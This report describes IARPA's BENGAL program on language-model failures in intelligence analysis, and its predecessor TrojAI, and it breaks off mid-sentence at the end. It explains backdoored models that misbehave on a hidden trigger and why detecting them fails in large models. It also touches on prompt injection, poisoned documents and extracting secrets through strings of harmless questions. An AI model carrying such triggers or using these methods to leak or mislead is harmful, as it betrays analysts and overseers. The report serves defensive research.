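# IARPA's BENGAL program on the weaknesses of large language models in intelligence analysis

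## IARPA, its seedling programs and the standards of intelligence analysis

BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) is a US government research program on how large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can fail, mislead or leak information when intelligence analysts use them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced it in 2023. According to IARPA's *BENGAL* page, it is a two-year "super seedling" that begins in 2026.

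IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other agencies of the US intelligence community (IC). According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, the government set it up in 2007, in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, to invest in risky research on the agencies' hardest problems and give them the results. IARPA does not collect intelligence or send equipment into the field.

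### How IARPA pays for research

Outside organisations do IARPA's research. A program manager, appointed on rotation, frames a problem. IARPA then publishes a broad agency announcement (BAA), an open call for proposals on set topics, and a panel of subject experts picks the ones to fund. An organisation that wins a contract is called a "performer". Catherine Cotell, then IARPA's deputy director of research, told Federal News Network in 2020 that performers include universities, small and large businesses and nonprofit research organisations, and that IARPA, unlike the National Science Foundation, typically pays them through procurement contracts rather than grants. Unlike a grant, which supports a scientist's project, a contract obliges the performer to deliver something, which in BENGAL's case is working prototype software. A test and evaluation (T&E) partner, an independent body such as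 a national laboratory, then checks what the performers have delivered.

IARPA's full programs typically run for three to five years toward measurable goals, according to its archived *Organization* page. According to its *Seedlings* page, a seedling typically lasts 9 to 12 months, costs under $1 million and is meant to take an idea "from disbelief to doubt". Cotell used the same phrase and added that IARPA may invest further once an idea reaches the stage of doubt.

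A super seedling falls between a seedling and a full program. The nearest precedent for BENGAL is B24IC, a biosecurity program that IARPA established in 2022. IARPA (2023) listed a length of 24 months, nine research teams and three T&E partners, and ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Awards Contracts to 9 Teams Under New Biointelligence & Biosecurity* reported two phases, of nine and fifteen months. IARPA titled the call for proposals *Biointelligence and Biosecurity for the Intelligence Community Seedling Research Topics*, which suggests that a super seedling is a group of seedling-sized projects under one name and one test plan. BENGAL also lasts two years, so its results should show whether an approach merits a full program, but it should not be expected to produce a system that the agencies could adopt as it stands.

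### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a sequence of tokens t₁, …, tₙ the network computes

p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ),

a probability, for every token in its vocabulary, that this token comes next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, until the answer is complete.

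Developers train the network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. This procedure makes a true statement probable when the training text repeats it often and consistently. When the text contains little on a subject, a false statement in the right style can be just as probable and read just as fluently.

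In retrieval, a search program finds the passages in a document collection that best match a user's question, and the software places them before the question in the model's input. The model then computes its answer from these passages as well as from its parameters. An agency can add new reports to the collection without retraining the model, and an analyst can check the answer against the source documents. The model may still misreport a passage, and anyone who can plant a document in the collection can influence the answer.

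An outside researcher's options for dealing with such faults depend on access to the model. White-box access means having the code or the parameters, so the researcher can inspect the network's internal computations or alter its weights. With black-box access, the researcher can only send inputs and look at outputs, as customers of most commercial models do. Deleting a fact from a model's weights therefore requires white-box access, while asking the same question five times and comparing the answers works on any model.

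### The rules an analyst answers to

An intelligence analyst takes reports from human sources, intercepted communications, satellite images, diplomatic cables and public material, works out what they mean together, and writes an assessment for an official or a commander. That reader rarely has time to read the underlying reports and often lacks permission to see them, so the analyst has to state in the assessment how good the evidence is.

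The National Intelligence University traces the present rules for intelligence analysis to two failures, the September 11 attacks and the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which used the language of confidence without explaining what it meant. In 2004 Congress required ODNI to have the agencies' products evaluated for their tradecraft, and in 2007 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has since been amended. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards. Four of the nine bear directly on what a language model would have to do for an analyst.

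*Source quality.* Analysts must identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe what affects their credibility: accuracy, completeness, age, the source's access to the facts, its motives and possible bias, and the chance that an adversary is hiding or faking something.

A product must distinguish the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions (suppositions that frame or support an argument) and judgments (conclusions from the intelligence, the analysis and the assumptions). When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The directive does not ask analysts to stay within their sources, and under a separate standard on accuracy, ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. A summarising tool that never went beyond the text would fall short of these rules, as would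 one that presented its own guesses as reported facts.

*Alternatives.* Analysts should present plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have large consequences. They should also name the indicators that would make each hypothesis more or less likely.

*Uncertainty.* Analysts must separate their estimate of an event's likelihood from their confidence in the basis for that estimate. Confidence depends on the logic, the analyst's grasp of the topic, and the quantity and quality of the sources. ODNI prescribes two sets of terms for likelihood, and each term has a fixed probability range.

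| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets of likelihood terms, and a product that does so needs a disclaimer. ODNI also forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule, because a hurried reader may mistake the confidence level for the likelihood. The two can differ, since an analyst can have high confidence that an event has a roughly even chance of happening.

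An older survey shows why ODNI standardized its terms for probability. *Def of Estimative Expressions*, an article on the CIA's website, reports replies from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They agreed well enough on the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but not on that of "possible", which ODNI's table omits. A language model's own probabilities don't directly estimate how likely an event such as an attack is. A probability of 0.9 for the next token measures how well a word fits the text so far. A model that writes "very likely" may also have copied the phrase from the style of similar documents.

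The remaining tradecraft standards concern relevance to the customer, clear argument, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy and the use of visuals. Every agency must review its products against the standards and train its analysts in them each year. Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can go to an ombuds at ODNI after exhausting their own agency's procedures, or earlier if they doubt those procedures will keep the matter confidential.

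A companion ODNI rule, Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The endnote names the originator and gives the document's date, classification and an identifier that readers can use to find it. It should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. Analysts describe the quality of a source in a "source descriptor". ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base, which sources matter most, and where they corroborate or contradict one another. If a source may disappear, as a web page or a chat session can, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis, an agency may send out a product first and supply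 the sourcing within 30 days.

These requirements are stricter than a chatbot's practice of attaching links to its answers, since a link shows only that a related page exists. An endnote under Directive 206 ties a particular judgment to the document it depends on, and a reader who opens that document should easily see its relevance. ODNI has since supplemented the directive with a standard for open-source intelligence. According to Pangea Research, a private site, the standard also covers how analysts document their use of AI tools.

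Classification limits how open analysts can be about their sources. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Under the need-to-know principle, readers must have both a clearance at the right level and an official task that requires the particular information, so two analysts with identical clearances may have access to different files. The order also let officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something new.

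Endnotes let readers check a report's claims, but they can also reveal who an informant was. Analysts therefore mark each endnote with its own classification, and agencies remove the sourcing from anything they release to the public. For wider circulation within government, they write "tearlines", which ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) describes as versions of a report at the lowest classification that still protects sources and methods. Paper documents and databases can keep such markings attached to each paragraph, but a language model loses them in training, because a Secret report and a newspaper article alter the same parameters and no label records which fact came from which.

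### TrojAI

Before it announced BENGAL, IARPA had already spent years on one kind of hidden fault in AI models through TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence), which also belonged to its Office of Analysis, as Hansen (2024) reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. TrojAI dealt with models that someone has sabotaged with a trojan, or backdoor, which leaves a model working normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The example on IARPA's *TrojAI* page is a model that sorts people in images into soldiers and civilians, and that an adversary has altered to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault because the trigger is rare.

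IARPA issued the call for TrojAI in May 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase that covered more kinds of AI and included repairing models as well as detecting trojans. Four prime performers (ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) built the detectors. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the design in detail.

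The program ran in test rounds. For each round, the T&E teams built a set of models, planted trojans in about half, published some as training material and held back the rest. Each performer packaged its detector as self-contained software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was in charge of the test system, ran it on the hidden models on a machine cut off from the internet. If NIST had handed over the test models, researchers could have examined them by hand, which would have defeated the aim of an automatic detector. The scores appeared on a public leaderboard, which also accepted entries from teams outside the program. The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020, moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detection, and reached large language models in April 2024. Altogether the evaluators generated 19,264 models.

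Two approaches to detection worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models, but the signs of tampering are weaker in larger ones. Trigger inversion works backward from the suspected behaviour to an input that would trigger it. It takes far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach. Both were meant for white-box use, in which the detector received the finished model but not its original training data.

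False alarms were a problem throughout the program. A network can misclassify because an enemy tampered with it or because its developers trained it badly, and the two look alike from outside. Clean models also learn accidental shortcuts, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, that an attacker can exploit much like planted ones. Detectors that worked on images needed substantial rebuilding for text. The program also found no way to remove a trojan and be sure that nothing remained.

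In the April 2024 round, four teams told trojaned language models from clean ones without a single ranking error. But the test set held only 12 models, and every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on language models with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to about the level of guessing. A similar experiment with smaller question-answering models had reduced the detectors' performance only slightly. Language models made up 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, and the largest had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The perfect scores therefore show that detection can succeed against strong, simple triggers in models of modest size. Reese and colleagues call today's large models an unsolved security crisis in which traditional detection is obsolete, because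 there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or a turn in the conversation. This pessimism rests mostly on reasoning and on published attacks that the program did not itself test at that scale.

The evaluators also tried TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They caution that the incentive for such attacks will grow.

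TrojAI focused on detecting tampering in finished models. Finding poisoned items in a dataset was outside its initial scope, and it had little opportunity to study faults that arise during fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues write that the program feels as if it is ending too soon, and that others at IARPA and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are looking to continue the work.

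## What IARPA asked researchers for in 2023

TrojAI dealt only with planted triggers. In the summer of 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, IARPA began asking about all the ways in which a language model could mislead an analyst or leak secrets. By November it had published a call for proposals.

### From a request for information to a deadline

Agencies often issue a request for information (RFI) to gather ideas before they decide what to fund. IARPA published its *Characterizing Large Language Model Biases, Threats and Vulnerabilities RFI* (2023) on July 31 for planning purposes only, with replies due on August 21. Cate Burgan reported for MeriTalk that IARPA wanted ways of classifying the threats, descriptions of particular threats and their effects, and new methods of detecting or reducing them and of measuring confidence in a model's output. The request covered both white-box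 and black-box models. Organisations outside the United States could also reply, according to HSToday (2023), which reprinted much of the text. The reprint includes a line inviting cost estimates to support IARPA's "image simulation needs". Those needs are unrelated to language models, so the staff probably adapted the request from an older one.

The name BENGAL appeared on August 25 in IARPA's *BENGAL Proposers' Day* (2023), an invitation to a meeting where the agency would explain the planned program and possible bidders could look for partners. The RFI had closed only four days earlier, so the replies can hardly have done much to shape the program's aim. They may have influenced the topics, which IARPA did not publish until October. According to Nextgov's *IARPA teases event for large language model vulnerability mitigation tools*, the meeting allowed up to 20 five-minute "lightning talks".

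On October 20, four days before the meeting, IARPA released a six-page draft of the technical requirements, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023). In the meeting's listing on the government's contracting site, *BENGAL Proposer's Day* (2023), the agency promised to use the questions people submitted when it completed the final text. It published the final broad agency announcement on November 17 and then amended it five times. IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) Targeted Super Seedling* (2023) lists the changes.

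| Date | What IARPA did |
|---|---|
| November 17, 2023 | Published the BAA, with white papers due on December 5 and proposals on January 19 |
| November 20 | Moved the opening date for white papers from November 27 to December 1, and required a "quad chart" with each proposal |
| November 22 | Revised the technical section |
| November 29 | Moved the proposal deadline to January 29, and updated the list of outside organisations with access to the proposals |
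| December 20 | Changed the instructions for the technical and cost volumes, and supplied templates |
| January 24, 2024 | Moved the proposal deadline to February 9 |

IARPA answered 42 questions in five rounds. It revised the technical section on November 22 but did not list the changes in the log. The goal and subject matter stayed the same, since the log repeats the draft's statement of the aim word for word and a December 19 fact sheet describes the same four topics. The testing rules below date from October 2023, when the program manager, Timothy McKinnon, warned that the final BAA might differ.

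IARPA strongly encouraged, but did not require, teams to submit a white paper, a pitch of at most three pages, before a full proposal. It wanted the white paper to answer the "Heilmeier questions", which George Heilmeier devised when he directed DARPA in the 1970s: what the team is trying to do, how people do it now and with what limits, what is new and why it should work, what difference success would make, and how the team will measure progress. IARPA then recommended for or against submitting a full proposal, and promised to reply at least 30 days before full proposals were due.

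### The aim and the four topics

IARPA said in October that BENGAL aimed to understand and quantify the "threat modes" of language models, and to find new methods either to correct them or to work resiliently with imperfect models. A threat mode is a way in which a model can fail, mislead or help someone do harm. According to IARPA, threat modes may arise by accident from training on vast and poorly understood data, or the model's designers may have built them in.

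IARPA's August invitation used "address" where its October draft uses "correct", a stronger word. Correcting a model means removing the fault, usually by changing the model's parameters. An agency that rents a commercial model over the internet typically cannot do that, but it can have analysts or a second program check the output. IARPA allowed for both correcting models and working with imperfect ones. It also wrote in the October draft that applications for the intelligence community must "be free of erroneous outputs". No system that predicts probable next words can be expected to meet that standard, so working with imperfect models is the more realistic aim.

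The October draft set four topics, and a team could choose one or more:

- *Biases and induction of diverse analytical perspectives* covers methods of detecting slants in a model's output that could mislead an analyst, and of making models present contrasting views of an event.
- *AI hallucinations and inferences* covers methods of catching ungrounded output without also blocking correct or plausible conclusions that go beyond the sources.
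- *Safe information flow in sensitive environments* covers ways to let a model share as much as possible with people of different clearances while disclosing as little secret material as possible.
- *Working resiliently with imperfect or poisoned sources* covers ways to judge how reliable a source is and to extract what is sound from a biased, incomplete or malicious one.

IARPA later dropped the topic on bias. At the October meeting, McKinnon (2023) explained in *BENGAL Program Overview* that he had framed the topics broadly to attract varied proposals and that the subtopics were suggestions.

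### How far a model resembles an infected computer

The October draft also asked teams to build an analog to "virus scan" software, a comparison missing from the August invitation. The phrase reappears in IARPA's *BENGAL BAA* (2023), the announcement of November 17. IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes* (2023), a December article for the general reader, extended the comparison, describing how BENGAL's technology would probe language models for "nefarious code and applications", much as an antivirus program checks a computer.

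A classic antivirus program checks every file against a database of signatures, short sequences of bytes that occur in a known virus and almost nowhere else. If a file contains one, the program reports the file as infected, no matter who opens it or why. The method works because someone has already caught and catalogued the virus, and because the virus is a distinct piece of code that the program can delete without disrupting the rest of the computer.

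Most failures of language models lack these properties. A model computes a false sentence with the same parameters and the same steps as a true one, so a scanner has no separate piece to match or remove. A tester can only ask the model many questions and count the bad answers, which gives a failure rate for those questions and that version of the model. How much that rate matters depends on the job. Two Six Technologies, a national security contractor, made this point in a talk at the October meeting. Its *IARPA BENGAL Proposers Day* (2023) includes a table that rates known weaknesses of language models against three uses. Weak cross-cultural understanding gets a cross for social network surveillance and a tick for producing secure code. A tendency to write faulty code gets the opposite marks.

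Planted triggers are the closest match to a virus, because someone put them there and the model would be better without them. But TrojAI had only mixed success in detecting them. In October 2023, a slide in *BENGAL Proposers Day*, by the training company Eduworks, described attacks on a model during its training as "nearly impossible to detect with 100% certainty". Eduworks gave no evidence for this, but TrojAI's results support it.

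Two of IARPA's topics cover dangers that may not come from the model itself. A user might piece together a secret from a series of harmless questions, or the model might repeat a lie from a document that somebody planted in an agency's collection. The agency could scan the model thoroughly before installing it and find neither problem.

The proposal most like an antivirus scanner came from Noblis, a nonprofit technology company that works for the federal government. *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Emrey, 2023) described an automated system that treats a model as a black box. It sends the model a growing set of prompts designed to draw out particular behaviour, varies their wording, stores every input and output, and summarises the results in a scorecard. As with a database of virus signatures, a clean result covers only the attacks that someone has already thought of. A matched signature settles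 the question for that file, but a bad answer shows only that the model can fail on that prompt. The model may answer correctly the next time because it picks its words partly by chance.

Antivirus programs no longer rely on signatures alone. They also flag software that behaves suspiciously, which is closer to testing a language model. Even so, the antivirus comparison fits the product IARPA wanted better than the science behind it. An agency would install the tool with little effort, run it on one model after another, and repeat the tests when a vendor released a new version. IARPA left agencies to decide how to use the technology.

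### Phases, money and tests

Each project has a 12-month Phase A, in which the team shows that its idea works on a small scale, and an optional 12-month Phase B, which ends in a demonstration. McKinnon limited total funding to $4 million per team. He hoped to start in the summer of 2024.

Each phase had three tests. For Phase A, IARPA wanted software and a performance report at months 4, 7 and 10, and a final report at the end. Every project also had to provide a user interface, thorough documentation, and its software in a container, a package that includes everything the program needs to run, so that it behaves the same on another organisation's machines. IARPA would consider the test results and how easily the T&E partner could install the package when deciding which teams went on to Phase B.

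BENGAL has "no shared tasks", as McKinnon put it. Each team proposes its own project, metrics and targets, and runs its own evaluation. The test and evaluation partner then either validates the results at the team's site or repeats the evaluation on its own equipment. IARPA had not yet chosen that partner in 2023 and said it might be a government agency, a federally funded or university-affiliated research centre, or an Energy Department laboratory.

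In TrojAI, by contrast, every team took the same hidden tests. A common test would make little sense for BENGAL, where one team may be removing facts from a model while another rates the reliability of news outlets. Without one, however, nobody can rank the teams against one another, and a team could choose a test that favors it. McKinnon's rules on data add to this concern, because teams must also supply any datasets that the T&E partner uses to check them. The partner can confirm that the software gets the score the team reported, but it may have no independent material to show that the test resembles an analyst's work. IARPA mainly guarded against this when selecting projects. It required proposers to justify their targets against the current state of the art and promised to reject any project without a feasible plan for replication.

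Methods also had to work across different language models and their successive versions, so that a tool stays useful when an agency changes supplier. Teams had to state what access to a model their method needs and, where relevant, explain why it could not treat the model as a black box. This allowed white-box methods, but a method that deletes information from a model's parameters works only on models whose parameters the team can obtain. IARPA had asked for this kind of deletion and said it was not interested in filtering outputs, so some of the research it wanted could not apply directly to closed commercial models.

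### A worked metric

IARPA said a good metric should be easy to interpret and reproduce, allow confidence bounds, and give results that can be compared over time. The team should also be able to tell from a poor score what to change.

Suppose a team builds a tool that finds unsupported claims in a language model's summaries of news reports. The team collects 1,000 claims from the summaries, and human readers check each one against the reports. They judge 400 unsupported and 600 supported. A tool that flagged everything would catch all 400, so the team limits false alarms to 10% of the supported claims, or 60. The metric is the share of the 400 unsupported claims that the tool catches within that limit.

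The best existing tool catches 240 of them, which gives a baseline of 60%. The team sets a target of 75% for month 10 and, let us say, reaches it with 300. For a share p measured on n items, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.75 and n = 400 this gives 0.75 ± 0.042, or 71% to 79%. Since both tools judged the same claims, their lead over each other can be estimated directly from the cases where they disagree. Say the new tool catches b = 90 claims that the old one misses, and misses c = 30 that the old one catches. The lead is (b − c)/n = 60/400, or 15 percentage points, and its interval is

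(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which comes to 0.15 ± 0.052. The new tool is better by somewhere between 10 and 20 points.

If the test had only 40 unsupported claims in the same proportions, b would be 9 and c would be 3. The lead would still be 15 points, but the interval would run from −1 to 31. Because the interval includes zero, the T&E partner could not rule out that the new tool is no better than the old one.

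The proposal does well on some of IARPA's conditions. A reader can understand "75 of every 100 unsupported claims" without training, and the T&E partner can check the count by running the container on the same file. If the team sorts the missed claims by type (wrong dates, wrong names, invented causes), it will know what to fix next.

Comparing results over time is harder. A team that uses the same 400 claims at months 4, 7 and 10 will be tempted to tune its tool to them. If it draws fresh claims each time, chance will move the score by several points. If the team promises 65%, 70% and 75% at the three tests, the milestones are five points apart, which is about the margin of error on either side of each score. One test therefore can't reliably distinguish a team that is on schedule from one that is a milestone behind. Halving the margin takes four times as many unsupported claims, or 1,600,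 and people have to check each one by hand.

The team would also have to repeat the test on summaries from several language models and report each result separately, since a tool can have a good average and still fail on one model's summaries. The 600 sound claims should include conclusions that the reports support without stating. If the claims merely restate sentences from the reports, a tool can score well by flagging anything that goes beyond the text, and IARPA's complaint about existing methods was that they are too restrictive.

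### What IARPA ruled out

IARPA excluded several kinds of project:

- methods that do not carry over to other language models and their later versions
- systems integration, or engineering of existing approaches
- cybersecurity research that is not mainly about language models
- research that does not result in a working prototype
- approaches that need classified data
- work that another federal agency has already funded

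IARPA also excluded research that promised only gradual improvement. It preferred work that could revolutionise capabilities, or show that a revolution was possible, within ten years. That was a lot to ask of teams that also had to deliver installable software in the first year. Under hallucination, IARPA invited theoretical research on questions such as "are hallucinations inevitable?" This fits badly with its rule on prototypes, because a mathematician with a proof and no software would have had to join a team that was building a prototype.

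Because BENGAL excluded classified data, it was accessible to university researchers, who often have no clearance and want to publish. Teams working on secrecy had to use invented secrets, and IARPA asked them for unclassified tests that credibly simulate a setting where only some users may see sensitive information. McKinnon also required teams to be legally able to share their data with the government and the T&E partner, remove information that identifies individuals, and obtain approval or a waiver from an institutional review board, which oversees research on human subjects.

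### Who came on October 24

IARPA asked organisations that wanted partners to fill in IARPA's *Teaming Information Form* (2023), with drop-down menus for the skills they offered. The result, IARPA's *BENGAL Teaming Information Summary*, has 23 entries from 21 organisations. Nine are universities, and Virginia Tech appears three times. The rest range from small software firms to GE Aerospace Research and the consultancy Guidehouse. A count of the entries gives this picture:

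| Skill | Entries offering it | Entries seeking it |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 16 | 3 |
| Adversarial machine learning | 15 | 5 |
| Language model biases | 12 | 7 |
| Prompt injection | 8 | 6 |
| Language model data leakage | 4 | 6 |
| Language model probing | 3 | 9 |
| Deceptive messages aimed at individuals ("spearfishing" on the list) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination reduction | 1 | 0 |

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The people who signed up knew a good deal about such attacks and about explaining a model's decisions. Far fewer offered probing, the systematic questioning of a model, although a scanner would need this skill most and nine entries were looking for it. Only the University of California, Riverside, listed hallucination, and nobody listed the evaluation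 of sources by name. The menu of preset options probably explains part of this, since several phrases recur identically from entry to entry, while "Hallucination Reduction" looks typed in by the applicant. The list is therefore weak evidence that researchers cared little about hallucination in 2023. Columbia University is the only organisation on it that IARPA later named as a prime performer.

The talks were more commercial. Emrey copied IARPA's aim onto one of her Noblis slides but added "[apply]" after "find" in the phrase about finding novel methods. The change shows a mismatch, because IARPA had ruled out engineering existing approaches and several companies had come to offer that. One product Emrey presented was a fact checker that splits a model's output into single assertions and checks whether a body of trusted text implies or contradicts each one. An assertion that the text neither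 implies nor contradicts is the hard case for IARPA, because it could be an invention or a good inference.

In *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk*, Savas presented the defence contractor BlueHalo, which was looking for academic or small-business partners and offered specialised language models, multilingual data collection and a cluster of 48 graphics processors cut off from outside networks. Two Six Technologies said that 80% of its 600 employees held clearances at Top Secret or above, though these were of little use in a program without classified data. Eduworks warned that models trained on American and Western text would have biases that distort their answers about foreign threats.

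Some speakers focused more on the analyst than on the model. *BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Volkova and McCormack, 2023) introduced Aptima, a company whose cognitive scientists and engineers study how people work with AI. Peter Chew (2023), president of the small Galisteo Consulting Group, recommended following Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a standard work on how analysts' habits of mind cause errors, and giving people and machines the tasks each does best. He specialized in Russian and East European propaganda and hoped to join a team as a subcontractor.

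In *BENGAL Proposers' Day Lightning Talk*, Dong (2023) of the University of California, Riverside, described three ways to reduce factual errors in summaries: checking them against a database of facts, rewarding accuracy during training, and correcting the text afterwards. Her group also found that safety training on text alone gave little protection against attacks that combine text with images. This mattered to IARPA because its draft covered models that handle images as well as text-only models.

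## Selection, delay and start, 2024 to 2026

IARPA stopped accepting BENGAL proposals on February 9, 2024, and McKinnon hoped to begin work that summer. The research began in 2026, under a different program manager and a different director of IARPA. By then, the intelligence agencies had already expanded their use of AI.

### When the research began

The published start dates conflict. In its fact sheet of December 19, 2023, IARPA described a two-year effort beginning in 2024, but it was then still waiting for proposals and listed the performers as "TBD", so 2024 was only a plan. Hansen later wrote in MeriTalk that the program "began this year", in an article about a talk by Rick Muller, then IARPA's director, at a conference on AI in government. GovCIO Media & Research's *IARPA Director* dates the talk to November 7, and the organiser's *2024 AI Summit Top Takeaways* confirms that the year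 was 2024.

According to Hansen, Muller said that IARPA had decided on its source selections and performers. Source selection is the federal term for comparing proposals and choosing the winners, after which the agency must still negotiate and sign the contracts. Hansen also wrote that BENGAL had "made progress toward its launch", which does not fit a program already under way. The start date in the article probably comes from the fact sheet.

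Later evidence points to a 2026 start. In February 2026 IARPA's BENGAL page listed a two-year program beginning that year. By April 2 IARPA had cut the length to 18 months and kept the start date. *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*, a University of Illinois article (Adams, 2026), also dates the program to 2026.

A contract number supports this. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, acknowledges support from BENGAL under contract 56000026C0019. In standard federal numbering, the seventh and eighth characters give the fiscal year of the award. If IARPA follows that system, it awarded this contract in fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, almost eleven months after Muller's talk.

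On June 10, 2026, Adams described research in progress, so work on at least one project began between January and early June. An 18-month project that started then would end in the second half of 2027.

IARPA's page does not explain how the 18 months divide into phases. The 2023 plan had two 12-month phases, so at least one must be shorter now, more likely Phase B, which was optional from the beginning. If the first-year schedule still holds, each team's first software is due at month 4, between May and October 2026, and its third version at month 10, between November 2026 and April 2027. As of October 2026, BENGAL can be expected to have produced at most early prototypes and a few papers.

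### Who does the research

IARPA's page lists five prime performers: Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. It does not give their topics or subcontractors. One publicly known partnership is CEDAR, a project on hallucination that Columbia's Kathleen McKeown leads with Dilek Hakkani-Tur and Heng Ji of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The text-detection paper acknowledges Pennsylvania's language-processing group, so the contract it cites is probably Pennsylvania's.

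Four of the five prime performers are universities. None of the companies that gave talks at the October 2023 meeting, such as Noblis, BlueHalo and Two Six Technologies, became a prime performer, though some may be working as subcontractors. The selection fits IARPA's rule against engineering existing approaches. The people building the prototypes therefore mostly work in university laboratories, where few have written an intelligence assessment. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the program's test and evaluation partner, provides the outside check on their work.

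Los Alamos, an Energy Department laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, has a harder task than NIST had in TrojAI because it has to understand and reproduce five different evaluations. The 2023 schedule called for three tests per team in the first phase, which would mean 15 tests in ten months.

IARPA's page gives no award values. Under McKinnon's 2023 limit of $4 million per team, five teams would receive at most $20 million in total, and the shorter program may cost less. In his November 2024 talk, Muller said that private spending on AI "dwarfs" IARPA's, so the agency had to choose questions that matter to intelligence and that companies would not answer. His examples were AI compromises and AI biases, which he did not expect to matter to the wider market "in the next year or two".

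That argument depended on timing, and BENGAL spent more than half of Muller's two years waiting to start, even on the most generous reading, which has them end in November 2026. Companies that sell language models to businesses also have a commercial reason to reduce invented answers, so it was never clear that companies would neglect hallucination. The case for public money is stronger when the customer has unusual needs, such as a model that must share a secret with one cleared user and keep it from another. Bias, one of Muller's two examples, is no longer on the list of topics.

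McKinnon was BENGAL's program manager in the fact sheet and the solicitation, IARPA-BAA-24-03, but Steven Rieber had taken over by April 2026. Program managers rotate, so a change within two years is unremarkable. It does mean that Rieber will judge the results of work on topics McKinnon framed.

### What might explain the delay

IARPA gives no reason on its page for the late start. It took at most nine months, from February to November 2024, to choose the winners. Almost 14 more months passed before the beginning of 2026, and this second delay is harder to explain because IARPA had already chosen the winners.

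Changes of leadership may explain the delay. A new administration took office in January 2025, and Tulsi Gabbard became Director of National Intelligence the following month. New leaders often review programs that have not yet started. But Muller remained IARPA's director for some time, and in May 2025 Edwards (2025) reported for ExecutiveGov that Muller considered language models a major focus for IARPA's next AI cybersecurity program. Whether he meant BENGAL or a later program, he was still interested in the subject. Russell Miller had replaced him by April 2026.

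Gabbard's reorganisation, ODNI 2.0, is another possible cause of the delay. She announced it in August 2025 as a plan to cut the office's staff and close or merge some of its units. It could have slowed the signing of contracts that autumn, but it can't account for the whole delay because it came nine months after Muller's talk. A bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) published in May 2026 would abolish further ODNI units and transfer the National Intelligence University. It came too late to have delayed BENGAL, but it shows that ODNI's structure was still unsettled while the teams were starting work.

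IARPA may also have had to rework the program. Hansen listed four topics in November 2024, and by 2026 there were three. If any winning proposals dealt with bias, the dropped topic, IARPA would have had to drop or renegotiate them, which takes time. A shortage of money is also possible, but hard to test without award values or a program budget. All these explanations rest on timing alone, and more than one may be true.

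The delay left a gap between TrojAI and BENGAL. TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, told SIGNAL Media in May 2025 that the program would finish within weeks. He said its teams had produced more than 150 publications and that other researchers were using its data as a standard for studying poisoning attacks. BENGAL began at least half a year later with almost entirely different organisations.

### A faster route for other programs

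While BENGAL was getting under way, IARPA opened a quicker path for other AI projects, the Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA). IARPA's *ETA Proposers Day* (2025) promised "lean, agile programs" with results that agencies could apply directly. More than 550 people registered for the meeting in Rockville, Maryland, on January 7, 2026, according to IARPA (2026). On April 29, IARPA (2026) released five programs and tied them to ODNI 2.0, which it described as a vision for delivering technology to the agencies faster.

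Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, explained the legal difference. The accelerator uses prototype "other transaction" agreements, to which most of the rules for federal contracts do not apply. A project qualifies if it meets at least one of three conditions:

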